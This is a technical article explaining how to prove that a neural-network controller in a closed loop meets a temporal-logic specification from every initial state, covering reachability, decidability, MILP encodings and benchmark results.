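# Proving that a neural network controller meets a temporal specification from every initial state

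## The problem: initial states, trajectories and a specification

A neural network controller is a trained network that controls a system such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm. It receives the system's current state and returns an action, for example an acceleration or a torque. The action changes the state, the network receives the new state, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by having them imitate an existing controller. With either method, engineers can run the trained network as often as they like, but they cannot tell how it will behave by reading its weights.

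Formal verification, a discipline that began with computer hardware and software, produces a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case the requirement covers. For a controller, there are infinitely many cases because the system may start anywhere in a continuous region of states, so simulation cannot check them all.

### The closed loop and the claim

Write x for the state, π for the controller and f for the environment model, the equations that determine how the state changes under an action. In discrete time the next state is f(x, π(x)); in continuous time f gives the rate of change instead. Controller and model running together, each feeding the other, form the closed loop. From a starting state x₀ the loop follows a trajectory τ(x₀). Let I be the set of starting states of interest and φ the specification, a formal statement that each trajectory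 either satisfies or violates. The claim to prove is then:

for every x₀ in I, the trajectory τ(x₀) satisfies φ.

This wording follows *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey that puts every verification method it covers into this form. The methods come from control theory, program verification and machine learning, which share little vocabulary, so without a common form it is hard to tell whether two methods prove the same thing.

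A very small loop makes the claim concrete:

x' = x + π(x), with π(x) = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), I = [1, 2], and φ = "always x ≥ −0.5".

Here x' is the next state, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the most common building block of modern networks, so π is a network with a single hidden layer of two neurons. Only the first neuron is active for positive x and only the second for negative x, and in both cases π(x) = −0.5x. The true behaviour is therefore x' = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. After t steps, the possible states are exactly those in the interval from 1/2ᵗ to 2/2ᵗ. This interval never contains a negative number, so the claim holds at every step.

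A person can work this out in two lines. A verification method that does not apply the simplification has to work from two ReLU units and an addition, and even some well-regarded methods struggle with this case.

### What each ingredient fixes

The initial-state set is usually a box, with one interval per state variable, and a proof covers only the initial states inside it. The size of the box also strongly affects whether a proof succeeds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers an annual friendly competition between verification tools, describes one tool that could prove a claim about a quadrotor only after its developers had shrunk the initial intervals a hundredfold in each of six dimensions.

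The controller π is the network with its weights frozen, plus any arithmetic applied to its inputs or outputs. One benchmark in the competition subtracts 20 from the network's outputs before they reach the vehicle, and that subtraction is part of π. The definition of π also covers what the network observes. In *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), the controller receives a measurement perturbed by sensor noise, so one true state can lead to a range of actions.

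The environment model is where a claim makes contact with the world, or fails to. A proof concerns f. If the real car has worn tyres and f does not, the proof is about a different car. The usual way to buy some slack is a disturbance: a term that may take any value in a stated set at each step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the next state as

x + (F(x) + B·π(x) + ε)·δ, for any ε in a set E,

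where F describes how the state drifts by itself, B how the action enters, and δ is the length of the time step. One starting state now has many trajectories, and the claim has to hold for all of them.

Small modelling choices affect what a proof covers. The competition includes a unicycle model of a car whose acceleration has an unknown error w, with magnitude at most 0.0001. The JuliaReach team treats w as an unknown constant. This covers errors that stay constant for ten seconds but not errors that fluctuate within the same bounds, so "verified" means somewhat less for this model than the benchmark's wording suggests.

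The problem statement must settle two questions about time. The first is whether the controller acts at fixed intervals or continuously. Digital controllers use sample-and-hold, which means they read the state at fixed intervals and keep the action constant in between. The choice between the two can change whether a specification holds, even when the network, the physics and the formula stay the same, as the competition's single pendulum shows. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, and the specification requires the angle to stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 s. With a control period of 0.05 s, three tools prove that the specification holds. The fourth, immrax, supports only a controller that reacts continuously. With that controller the specification fails, because a simulation from the upper corner of the initial box is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 s.

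A related choice is whether to model the physics continuously or approximate it in discrete time steps. The formula of Akinwande and colleagues advances the state in steps of δ, so a theorem about those steps does not by itself cover what a physical system does between them.

The second decision is the horizon, the length of time the claim covers. Most proofs that compute reachable states cover only a fixed number of steps. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, contrast these with barrier certificates, functions of the state that can yield guarantees without a time limit.

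### Why checking the network alone is not enough

A large neighbouring field verifies neural networks in isolation. Its standard problem is to check that every input in a given set produces an acceptable output. For an image classifier, that might mean that no change of the pixels below a certain size alters the label. Researchers call this open-loop verification, and it has its own annual contest, VNN-COMP. Closed-loop problems, where the specification is over the states of the controlled system, belong to the ARCH-COMP contest instead. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction.

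The open-loop question is mostly the wrong one for a controller, because few actions are bad in themselves. Whether gentle braking is right depends on how far ahead the next car is and what happens over the following seconds. In the small loop, an open-loop verifier can establish that the action lies between −1 and −0.5 for x between 1 and 2, but this does not settle the claim. After one step the state may be 0.5, which is outside the input set already checked, so the verifier must be run again on a new input set that depends on the previous result.

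Everett identifies the feedback from the network's outputs to its next inputs as the central technical difficulty. Any slack in the bounds at one step widens the input set at the next, so the slack compounds.

Engineers could use the open-loop tools alone if they could translate the requirement on the loop into a requirement on the network. Tran and Xiang observe that this translation is a hard and largely open problem, even for a requirement like "avoid collisions" that is easy to state for a whole vehicle. In practice, closed-loop methods use open-loop techniques to bound what the controller can do over a set of states, and need another technique to track the physics.

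### Specifications as sets of trajectories

A specification φ can be treated as the set of good trajectories. The claim is then that every trajectory the loop can produce from an initial state in I belongs to φ. Most of the literature uses one of three kinds of specification, and the competition has examples of all three.

A safety specification requires the system never to enter a bad set. In one benchmark, a cart on a spring has a rotating weight inside it, and each of the system's four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. A reach specification requires the system to get to a target set. For the same cart, other controllers must bring its position and velocity into a small box within 5 seconds. A reach-avoid specification combines the two. For example, a robot must keep clear of a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be in its goal region at the end.

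Anything more elaborate needs a language. The most widely used one is linear temporal logic, LTL, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. Its raw material is a list of true-or-false statements about the state, called atomic propositions, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A trajectory becomes a sequence of labels, each recording which propositions are true at that moment. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build the logic from the usual "not" and "and" plus two temporal operators. X p ("next") is true at a position if p is true one position later. p U q ("until") is true if q is true now or at some later position and p is true at every position before that. The two operators that people use most are abbreviations:

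F p = true U p ("eventually p"), and G p = not F not p ("always p").

Nesting temporal operators produces requirements that would be awkward to state as a reward. The table lists common patterns and where each falls in Zohar Manna and Pnueli's 1990 classification, which orders temporal properties by the kind of evidence that counts for or against them.

| Requirement | Formula | Class | What a finite stretch of trajectory can settle |
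|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the bad set | G ¬bad | safety | a violation |
| Get to the target at some time | F target | guarantee | satisfaction |
| Get to the target and never enter the bad set | F target ∧ G ¬bad | obligation | a violation |
| Return to a place again and again | G F place | recurrence | nothing |
| Settle somewhere for good | F G place | persistence | nothing |
| Answer every request | G (request ⇒ F response) | recurrence | nothing |

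Obligations are the Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties. A sixth class, reactivity, consists of the Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties and covers everything else that LTL can express. The last column matters in practice. One ten-second run that violates a safety claim is enough to refute it. No finite run can refute "eventually", because the system might reach the target a second later, and a finite run can neither prove nor refute the recurrence and persistence patterns in the table. If "eventually" has a deadline, as in "reach the target within 5 seconds", a run settles it either way once the 5 seconds are over.

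A formula is also easy to get wrong. In the running example of the survey by Tumova and colleagues, a robot must patrol a kitchen, recharge periodically, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. The last condition appears in their formula as ¬G epoxy, which means only that the robot is not always on the epoxy. It should be G ¬epoxy, which means that the robot is never on the epoxy. A robot that crosses the epoxy floor every day would satisfy the condition as printed. If specialists can make this mistake in a tutorial, it can also happen in a safety case, and no verification method would detect it, because the method checks the controller only against the formula it is given.

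Converting a physical trajectory into a label sequence also requires choosing when to record a label. One can record a label whenever a proposition becomes true or false, whenever the robot enters a new grid cell, or at fixed time intervals. This choice determines what "next" means in the specification. With fixed intervals, the robot can also briefly enter and leave the bad set between two samples, so the label sequence doesn't show it.

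#### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

LTL has no built-in notion of deadlines or distances, which control engineers care about. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds both. Its propositions are inequalities μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the state x, and its temporal operators have time intervals. For example, G with the interval [0, 5] means "at all times in the next 5 seconds", and F with the same interval means "at some time in the next 5 seconds".

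Because the propositions have numbers behind them, a formula can return a number too. This robustness value, written ρ, measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. The rules, in the version that Tumova and colleagues give, are short:

- for an inequality μ(x) ≥ 0, ρ is μ(x) at the current time;
- for "not p", it is minus the value for p;
- for "p and q", it is the smaller of the two values;
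- for "always p" over an interval, it is the minimum of p's value over that interval;
- for "eventually p", it is the maximum.

"Until" combines these. For "p until q", each moment at which q might come true gets a score, which is the smaller of q's value then and p's lowest value up to then. ρ is the highest score.

In the small loop, "always x ≥ −0.5" has μ(x) = x + 0.5. Over three steps, the trajectory from 1 is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, so μ takes the values 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.625. The robustness value is the smallest of these, 0.625. Over an unlimited horizon it is 0.5, which μ approaches but never reaches.

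Papers differ on whether a robustness of exactly zero counts as satisfaction. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) counts a formula as satisfied if and only if ρ is at least zero, whereas *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) requires ρ to be strictly positive. Under the rules above, neither equivalence holds for every formula once negation is allowed. Where μ(x) = 0, the inequality μ(x) ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, yet both have robustness zero. For every formula, a positive value does imply satisfaction and a negative value implies violation, so in a careful proof the goal is a strictly positive lower bound on ρ.

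The magnitude of ρ is useful as well as its sign. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that ρ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that if two trajectories never differ by more than some small amount, their robustness values differ by at most a fixed multiple of it. Minimum and maximum do not amplify differences, so the multiple depends only on the functions μ. If a trajectory's robustness is sufficiently positive, nearby trajectories therefore satisfy the specification too, and several later methods rely on this. However, ρ measures only the single worst instant and ignores how long a violation lasted. In a formula that combines a distance with an angle, it also compares metres with radians, so its magnitude depends on how the author scaled the two.

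#### Omega-regular properties

The most general class of specifications in common use is defined by automata. An omega-automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite label sequence one element at a time, changes its internal state, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to which internal states it visits infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must keep returning to two offices. Their automaton has three states. It advances when the robot visits the first office, advances again when the robot visits the second, and then returns to its starting state. It accepts exactly the sequences that make it return there infinitely often.

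These automata can check the omega-regular properties. Every LTL formula translates into such an automaton, but some automata have no LTL equivalent. A standard example is the property "p is true at every second step and can be true or false at the steps in between", which requires tracking whether a step is odd or even. LTL cannot do this.

### A realistic instance: cruise control

The adaptive cruise control benchmark, which Sasaki and colleagues describe in full, has enough detail to show what a complete problem statement looks like. Two cars drive in one lane. Each has a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, and both obey the same equations:

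ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v²,

where the dot means rate of change, c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, and the last term stands for air drag. The actual acceleration thus follows the command with a lag of about half a second.

The network drives the rear car. It has five layers of 20 neurons and receives five numbers: the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the rear car's velocity, the distance to the front car and the relative velocity. Every 0.1 s it returns the command c for the rear car, which stays constant until the next update. The front car brakes with c = −2 from the start.

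The initial-state set is this box:

- front car: position in [90, 110], velocity in [32, 32.2], acceleration 0;
- rear car: position in [10, 11], velocity in [30, 30.2], acceleration 0.

For the next 5 seconds, the distance between the cars must be at least the safe distance, which is 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. In STL this is "always, over [0, 5], x_front − x_rear − 10 − 1.4·v_rear ≥ 0", and the robustness value of a trajectory is the smallest value of the left side of the inequality during the 5 seconds. Over that time the network makes 50 decisions, each depending on the results of the earlier ones.

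The scenario is undemanding, since even a controller that held the rear car's speed at 30.2 would meet the specification. At the start the distance is at least 90 − 11 = 79 and the safe distance at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28, which leaves a margin of nearly 27. Without the drag term, the front car's equations can be solved by hand. The front car slows from 32 to 23 in 5 seconds and covers 139.5 units of distance, while the rear car covers 151 at constant speed. The gap shrinks from 79 to 67.5, still well above 52.28. If both cars continued this way, the gap would fall below the safe distance after about 6.7 seconds.

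The benchmark fairly tests whether a tool can track a network and nonlinear physics through 50 rounds of feedback without losing precision. It is weak evidence of good driving, because a proof covering 5 seconds rules out wild behavior during that time but does not show whether the car would have braked in time.

### From trajectories to sets of states

No method can examine the trajectories from I one by one. Many methods instead track the reachable set R_t, which contains every state the loop can occupy at time t when it starts anywhere in I. Safety and reach specifications place different conditions on these sets, and the difference is easy to overlook.

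For safety, every R_t up to the horizon must miss the bad set. For reaching a target at a fixed time N, all of R_N must lie inside the target, because a partial overlap means that only some starting states lead there. In the small loop, R₂ is [0.25, 0.5] and R₃ is [0.125, 0.25]. If the target is [0, 0.3], the loop is inside it at step 3 from every starting state, but at step 2 only from some. Everett defines reach-avoid verification with the same two tests, requiring the last set to lie inside the goal and every set to miss the avoid region for its time step.

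When a target must be reached *by* some time rather than *at* that time, trajectories from different initial states may arrive at different times under the definition of Akinwande and colleagues. For example, if the target in the small loop is [0.3, 0.6], trajectories that start between 1 and 1.2 are inside it after one step and those that start between 1.2 and 2 are inside it after two, so every trajectory arrives. Yet neither R₁ = [0.5, 1] nor R₂ = [0.25, 0.5] fits inside the target, and no other R_t does either. A method that looks for a single time at which the entire set is inside the target will therefore fail to prove this true claim. Splitting I at 1.2 and treating the two parts separately fixes this, which is one reason so many tools split their initial sets.

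Formulas like "answer every request" are even harder for this approach because they relate states at different times on the same trajectory. A sequence of reachable sets does not record which states at one time lead to which states at a later time.

### Sound, complete, and the three possible answers

Exact reachable sets usually cannot be computed for nonlinear loops, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the exact set and perhaps more. This is enough for a proof in both of the cases above, because if the larger set avoids the bad states or lies inside the target, so does the exact set.

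The converse fails because the computed set can include bad states that no trajectory reaches. In the small loop, the true set after one step is [0.5, 1]. A tool that reports [0, 1.5] is correct, and its set is still tight enough to prove the claim for that step. A tool that reports [−0.6, 1.5] is also correct, but its set overlaps the region below −0.5, and the overlap doesn't show whether a trajectory enters that region or the approximation is too loose. Simulated trajectories instead give a set that is too small, so they can miss a bad state just beyond the samples.

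A method is sound if it never reports "verified" when the claim is false of the model. It is complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Completeness is harder, and for many of these loops it is theoretically impossible. Where it is possible, it requires restrictive assumptions. For example, Tran and Xiang report exact and complete analysis for linear physics in discrete time with ReLU controllers. Akinwande and colleagues explain that verifiers for networks in isolation start from sound but loose bounds and recover completeness by branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases until each is proved or refuted.

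The tool therefore returns one of three answers. "Verified" means that it has a proof. "Falsified" means that it has a starting state in I whose trajectory violates φ. "Unknown" means that it has neither. The claim may be true but the sets too loose to prove it, or it may be false but the violation hard to find.

Falsifying a specification also takes care, because ordinary simulations have rounding and integration errors. CORA's developers, who entered another tool in the competition, first run random simulations. If one violates the specification, they recompute that run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting "falsified".

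Searching for a violation is a research field in its own right, called falsification. Verification tries to prove that for every x₀ in I the trajectory satisfies φ. Falsification, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, tries to prove the negation, that there is an x₀ in I whose trajectory violates φ. One such x₀ is enough, so the search needn't be exhaustive and can use a simulator instead of equations. If the search finds no violation, though, one may still exist.

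### Four axes of comparison

Methods for proving this claim differ in what they assume about the controller (only ReLU units, say, or any smooth function), what they assume about the environment model (that it is linear, deterministic or even known), how well they scale with network size and the number of state variables, and which specifications they can handle. Manganaris and colleagues order their survey by specification, because methods that support richer specifications typically scale worse and need stronger assumptions about both the controller and the environment.

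Proof methods therefore fall into three groups according to the specifications they handle. Methods that replace the continuous system with a finite graph can handle any omega-regular specification, but few researchers now use them, because the graphs become extremely large and are hard to build faithfully. Methods that compute reachable sets handle the obligation class, though in practice they are mostly used for reach-avoid specifications. Certificate functions, which prove a claim through inequalities on a single function of the state, handle invariance (staying in a safe region) and stability (settling at a point or path), and they scale comparatively well. Falsification and run-time monitoring, which checks the system while it operates, fall outside these groups because neither proves the claim in advance.

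This is convincing as a tendency, but the survey itself records exceptions. One is a 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues that builds a single network mapping each initial state to the robustness value of its trajectory. Standard open-loop tools, which were designed for simpler properties, can then check a general STL formula.

The ladder ranks methods by the formulas they can prove and leaves out the time horizon, so it can mislead. A certificate function is at the bottom because it proves simple formulas, but it can prove them for all time. A reachable-set computation can prove a richer formula but usually covers only a few seconds of simulated operation. The cruise control car's guarantee lasts five seconds, and holding the pedal still would also have met it, so a simple formula with no time limit would be worth more there.

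## What theory says can be decided

An algorithm that always finishes with the right answer is possible for some versions of the claim and impossible for others, depending mostly on the horizon and the form of the environment model.

### A single network is already hard

The open-loop problem is to decide whether a ReLU network maps any input in one set to an output in another, with both sets defined by linear inequalities. If the second set consists of the unacceptable outputs, any such input is a counterexample, and showing that there are none proves that the network never produces an unacceptable output from the first set.

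This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

The hardness proof translates 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a network. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is something like "a or not b or c". If true is 1, false is 0 and s = a + (1 − b) + c, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network can add up these values for all n clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes the network output n. Because the inputs are real numbers, the proof must also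 rule out values such as a = 0.5. A second output, ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a), measures the distance from a to 0.5, and requiring it to equal 0.5 leaves only 0 and 1.

This construction needs only one hidden layer, which fits the result in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that one layer is enough for hardness. The problem is also in NP, because guessing which ReLUs are active reduces the network to a linear function, and linear programming can then check the rest in polynomial time.

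Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit the theorem to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. The proof in that paper had a gap because a guessed input could contain real numbers with infinitely many digits, so the proof must show that a solution of manageable length exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, supplied the missing bound on that length.

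### Without a time limit, the loop is undecidable

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies a ReLU network in a loop with a piecewise-linear environment model, which is linear on each region of a divided state space. The model may return up to b possible next states, for instance because a pilot can follow an instruction in b different ways. Each starting state then has a branching tree of futures, so specifications are written in computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas can require a property to hold on every path or on some path.

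No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether all paths eventually satisfy a given linear inequality. This holds even when b = 1 and I contains a single state, which leaves only one trajectory to examine.

The proof builds a loop that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Whether a Turing machine ever halts is undecidable. The machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The loop's state holds the machine's internal state, the symbol under the head, and two decimal numbers whose digits encode the tape to the left and right of the head. Suppose the left number is 0.21, the right number is 0.201, and the machine writes a 1 and moves right. The left number becomes (1 + 0.21)/10 = 0.121. The symbol under the head becomes 2, the first digit of the right number, and the right number becomes 10 × 0.201 − 2 = 0.01.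 The loop reaches its target if and only if the machine halts.

The decimal number that encodes the tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot extract the first decimal digit of an arbitrary number, which changes discontinuously. With only these three digits, ten times the number always lies in [0, 0.3), [1, 1.3) or [2, 2.3), so a continuous function can equal the first digit on each interval and change value in the gaps between them.

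Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem remains undecidable even when the environment does nothing and the next state is simply the controller's output. Their network imitates a two-counter machine, a program with two whole-number counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Halting is undecidable for these machines too. The state consists of the current line number p and the two counters. Since p is a whole number, a = ReLU(1 − |p − 7|) equals 1 on line 7 and 0 on every other line. If line 7 is "add 1 to counter c", the network computes c + a, and if it is "subtract 1 from c", it computes ReLU(c − a). Both leave c unchanged on other lines, where a is 0.

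The resulting network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights. A second version needs only one hidden layer, but it has more inputs and outputs and takes seven passes around the loop to do what the first network does in one.

These theorems concern algorithms that must work for every loop, so they do not rule out a proof for any particular controller. For example, the small loop from the previous section has a two-line proof that covers all time. The constructions also rely on idealised numbers. Bounding the state space would rule out the two-counter machine, whose counters can grow forever, but not the Turing machine, whose numbers stay within a small range and have unlimited digits. If a computer simulates the loop in 32-bit arithmetic, there are finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle, but four state variables already allow 2¹²⁸ combinations.

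Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability is semi-decidable for a class of environments that includes linear models switching between finitely many modes. An algorithm can compute exactly which states are reachable after one step, then two, and so on. It eventually detects any controller that leads from some initial state to the bad set, but it may run forever without proving that a safe controller is safe.

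### What a bounded horizon buys

Akintunde and colleagues then restrict the logic to formulas about a fixed number of future steps, such as "on every path, the state is safe for the first k steps". This makes verification decidable, with a complexity upper bound of coNExpTime, the class of problems in which a computer can check a counterexample in exponential time.

The upper bound comes from writing the whole question as one constraint system. The operator "on every next state" needs a separate copy of the remaining constraints for each of the b next states, so k nested operators produce about bᵏ copies. The lower bound is PSpace-hardness, which means the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The proof encodes Boolean formulas whose variables are quantified by "for all" and "there exists". The environment branches on the value of each variable, the path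 operators act as the quantifiers, and the network evaluates the formula at the end.

Deciding plain safety over k steps is easier. A violation consists of one initial state and one path of length k, and a computer can check both quickly. The problem is coNP-complete, as is proving that a single network has no bad input. Adding steps makes the instance larger but does not put the problem in a harder class.

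*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) considers a richer model with several controllers, each with an internal memory, and specifications in LTL. Verification is still decidable for bounded formulas and undecidable in general for unbounded ones.

### One binary variable per ReLU

An exact method exists when the horizon is bounded and the model is piecewise linear. It unrolls the loop by giving the state at each step its own variables and adding constraints that tie each state to the next through the network and the environment model. Further constraints require the first state to lie in I and the trajectory to violate φ. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the controller meets φ from every state in I.

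Most of the constraints are linear equations. The exception is the ReLU. Let z be its input and y its output, and suppose that z is known to lie between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u. With a binary variable δ that is either 0 or 1, four inequalities capture y = ReLU(z) exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second forces y = z, and the first then makes z non-negative. If δ = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z cannot be positive. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for which powerful commercial solvers exist. A solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an easy linear program. If this relaxed program has no solution, neither does the original, and the solver stops. Otherwise it picks one δ and examines the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately.

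Over three steps, the small loop evaluates its two ReLUs three times, which gives six binary variables and 2⁶ = 64 nominal activation patterns. Only one of these patterns occurs from I = [1, 2], because the state stays positive.

How soon a tool detects this depends on how tight its bounds are. At the first step x lies in [1, 2], so both signs are certain and neither ReLU needs a binary variable. Crude interval arithmetic treats x and 0.5x as unrelated, so it places the next state in [1, 2] − [0.5, 1] = [0, 1.5], which still settles both signs. The following step gives [0, 1.5] − [0, 0.75] = [−0.75, 1.5], which leaves two binary variables. The solver fixes their values immediately, because the program also contains the exact equations x₁ = 0.5x₀ and x₂ = 0.5x₁. These force x₂ ≥ 0.25, which contradicts every pattern except the true one. A tool that tracks the formula 0.5x instead of intervals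 has no binary variables left.

Worst-case complexity is therefore a poor guide to how long a given instance takes to verify. The network in the 3SAT reduction is hard because every ReLU can be active or inactive and these choices interact. In a closed loop with a trained controller, many ReLUs may have inputs that keep the same sign over all the relevant states, and tight bounds let the verifier replace those ReLUs with linear functions before the search starts.

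### The same question, from two hours to a fifth of a second

Akintunde and colleagues tested two algorithms on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system made of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Once a second, one of the networks advises the pilot to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot responds with one of three accelerations. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The property to be checked is that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, whichever accelerations the pilot chose.

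The monolithic algorithm generates a single program with extra binary variables for the pilot's choices. The compositional algorithm generates a separate program for each sequence of choices, 3ᵏ in all, and stops as soon as one has a solution. In 2022 the group published a successor tool, VenMAS, which computes much tighter bounds on every variable before calling the solver. The table gives times for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, at which the claim is true for every k shown, and the compositional runs are sequential.

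| k | Constraints in the 2020 monolithic program | 2020, monolithic | 2020, compositional | VenMAS, monolithic | VenMAS, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,759 | 23 s | 26 s | 0.12 s | 0.13 s |
| 4 | 14,542 | over 2 h | 110 s | 0.14 s | 0.26 s |
| 6 | 22,116 | over 2 h | 2,174 s | 0.18 s | 1.6 s |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.48 s | 170 s |

In 2020 the compositional algorithm was clearly better, and eight parallel processes cut its time from 2,174 seconds to 797. With tighter bounds, the monolithic approach was faster because its program became almost trivial, while the compositional algorithm still had to generate 3ᵏ programs, and its times roughly triple with each step. The newer tests used a slightly faster processor and a newer version of the solver, but these cannot account for a factor of 40,000.

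Deciding a claim can take a long time whether it is true or false. With k = 10, VenMAS's monolithic algorithm took 2.7 seconds for an initial descent of 37.5 feet per second and 1,761 seconds for one of 40, and it produced no answer within an hour for one of 43.5. The networks and the horizon were the same in all three cases. The slow cases probably took longer because they lie near the border between safe and unsafe starting states, where bounds are loose and more ReLUs stay undecided.

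No algorithm is always the fastest. In a second test, a controller crosses a slippery three-by-three grid with two holes, where each move may go in any of three directions. The monolithic algorithm took 3,476 seconds to prove that the controller avoids the holes for eight steps, while the compositional algorithm took about 10. The monolithic program has to use bounds that cover all three possible next tiles at once, and these are too loose to fix many ReLUs as active or inactive.

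Hosseini and colleagues report a similar benefit from bounds for a simulated moon lander whose controller has memory. An older encoding timed out at 10,000 seconds for six or more steps. For ten steps, a more direct encoding took between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds. Their own encoding, which first removes every ReLU whose sign is certain, took between 396 and 553. They say it is faster than the direct encoding by about an order of magnitude at larger horizons, but their figures for ten steps show a factor of about four.

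The verification is not strictly exact, because the solver works in floating-point arithmetic and by default accepts constraints violated by up to a millionth. A property that appears to hold by a very narrow margin is therefore not proved. The VerticalCAS model also replaces a continuous range of pilot accelerations with three values, so the proof does not cover accelerations between them.

### Ways out

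Bounding the horizon gives exact answers only for piecewise-linear models. Drag that grows with the square of speed is not piecewise linear, nor is the sine in a pendulum's equation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) cites earlier results that safety is undecidable for non-linear physics even over a finite time, whatever the controller. A piecewise-linear model can approximate a non-linear one as closely as desired, but a proof about the approximation applies to the original model only if the constraints also include the approximation error.

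The usual alternative is to give up completeness and over-approximate the reachable states.

A finite computation can still settle a claim without a time limit if it finds the right evidence. For example, a path that returns to an earlier state without having met the target refutes an "eventually" claim, because it can repeat forever. Hosseini and colleagues search for such a path, which they call a lasso, but their published algorithm only checks whether the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. This test is too weak because it doesn't check that a single path visits the shared state at both times. In the small loop, [1, 2] and [0.5, 1] share the state 1 although no trajectory ever returns to an earlier state, so the test would wrongly refute the true claim "eventually x ≤ 0.1".

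One can prove "always" by supplying an invariant, a set of safe states that contains I and that the loop never leaves. However, some safe piecewise-linear loops have no invariant made of finitely many regions with flat sides. A computer can check whether a given set of this kind is an invariant, so if every safe loop had one, an algorithm could test candidates one after another while also searching for violations step by step. One of the two searches would always end, which would decide whether any such loop is safe, and that problem is undecidable.

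## Proofs that compute every state reached, forward in time

A tool that settles for over-approximations can push the whole initial-state set through the loop at once, one control period at a time:

1. Take a set that contains I as the current set.
2. Find a set U that contains every action the controller can return for a state in the current set.
3. Find a set that contains every state the environment model can reach after one control period, from any current state under any action in U. This is the new current set.
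4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the horizon.
5. Compare the sets with φ, using the tests for safety and reach specifications from the first section.

The result is sound because each set contains every state that can follow from the set before it. Step 2 requires the network's weights, and step 3 requires the equations of the environment model. A simulator cannot replace the equations, because a run gives only one next state and does not bound the others.

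If the system evolves in continuous time, the tool must also cover the states reached between two control updates. It can try a box B and check that X + [0, h]·f(B) lies inside B, where X is the current set, h is the length of the time step and f(B) contains all rates of change in B. If the check succeeds, no trajectory that starts in X can leave B during the step. For the equation ẋ = −x with X = [1, 2] and h = 0.1, the box B = [0.7, 2.1] works because the rates lie between −2.1 and −0.7, so the formula gives [0.79, 2]. The tool then uses B to bound the error of a more accurate formula for the states at the end of the step.

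### What plain intervals lose

The simplest sets are boxes, with one interval per state variable. In the small loop, the intervals computed in the previous section already extend below −0.5 at step 2, so the proof fails.

| Step | True set | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

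The computed interval grows by half at every step. After ten steps the true width is below 0.001 and the computed width is 57.7.

The first error is the 0 at step 1. Interval arithmetic gets it by combining the state 1 with the action −1, but the controller returns −1 only in state 2. This error, called lost dependency, occurs because the tool keeps only the range of the controller's actions and not which action belongs to which state.

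A tool that keeps the relation π(x) = −0.5x computes the exact set of reachable states at every step, and the proof succeeds for however many steps the tool computes.

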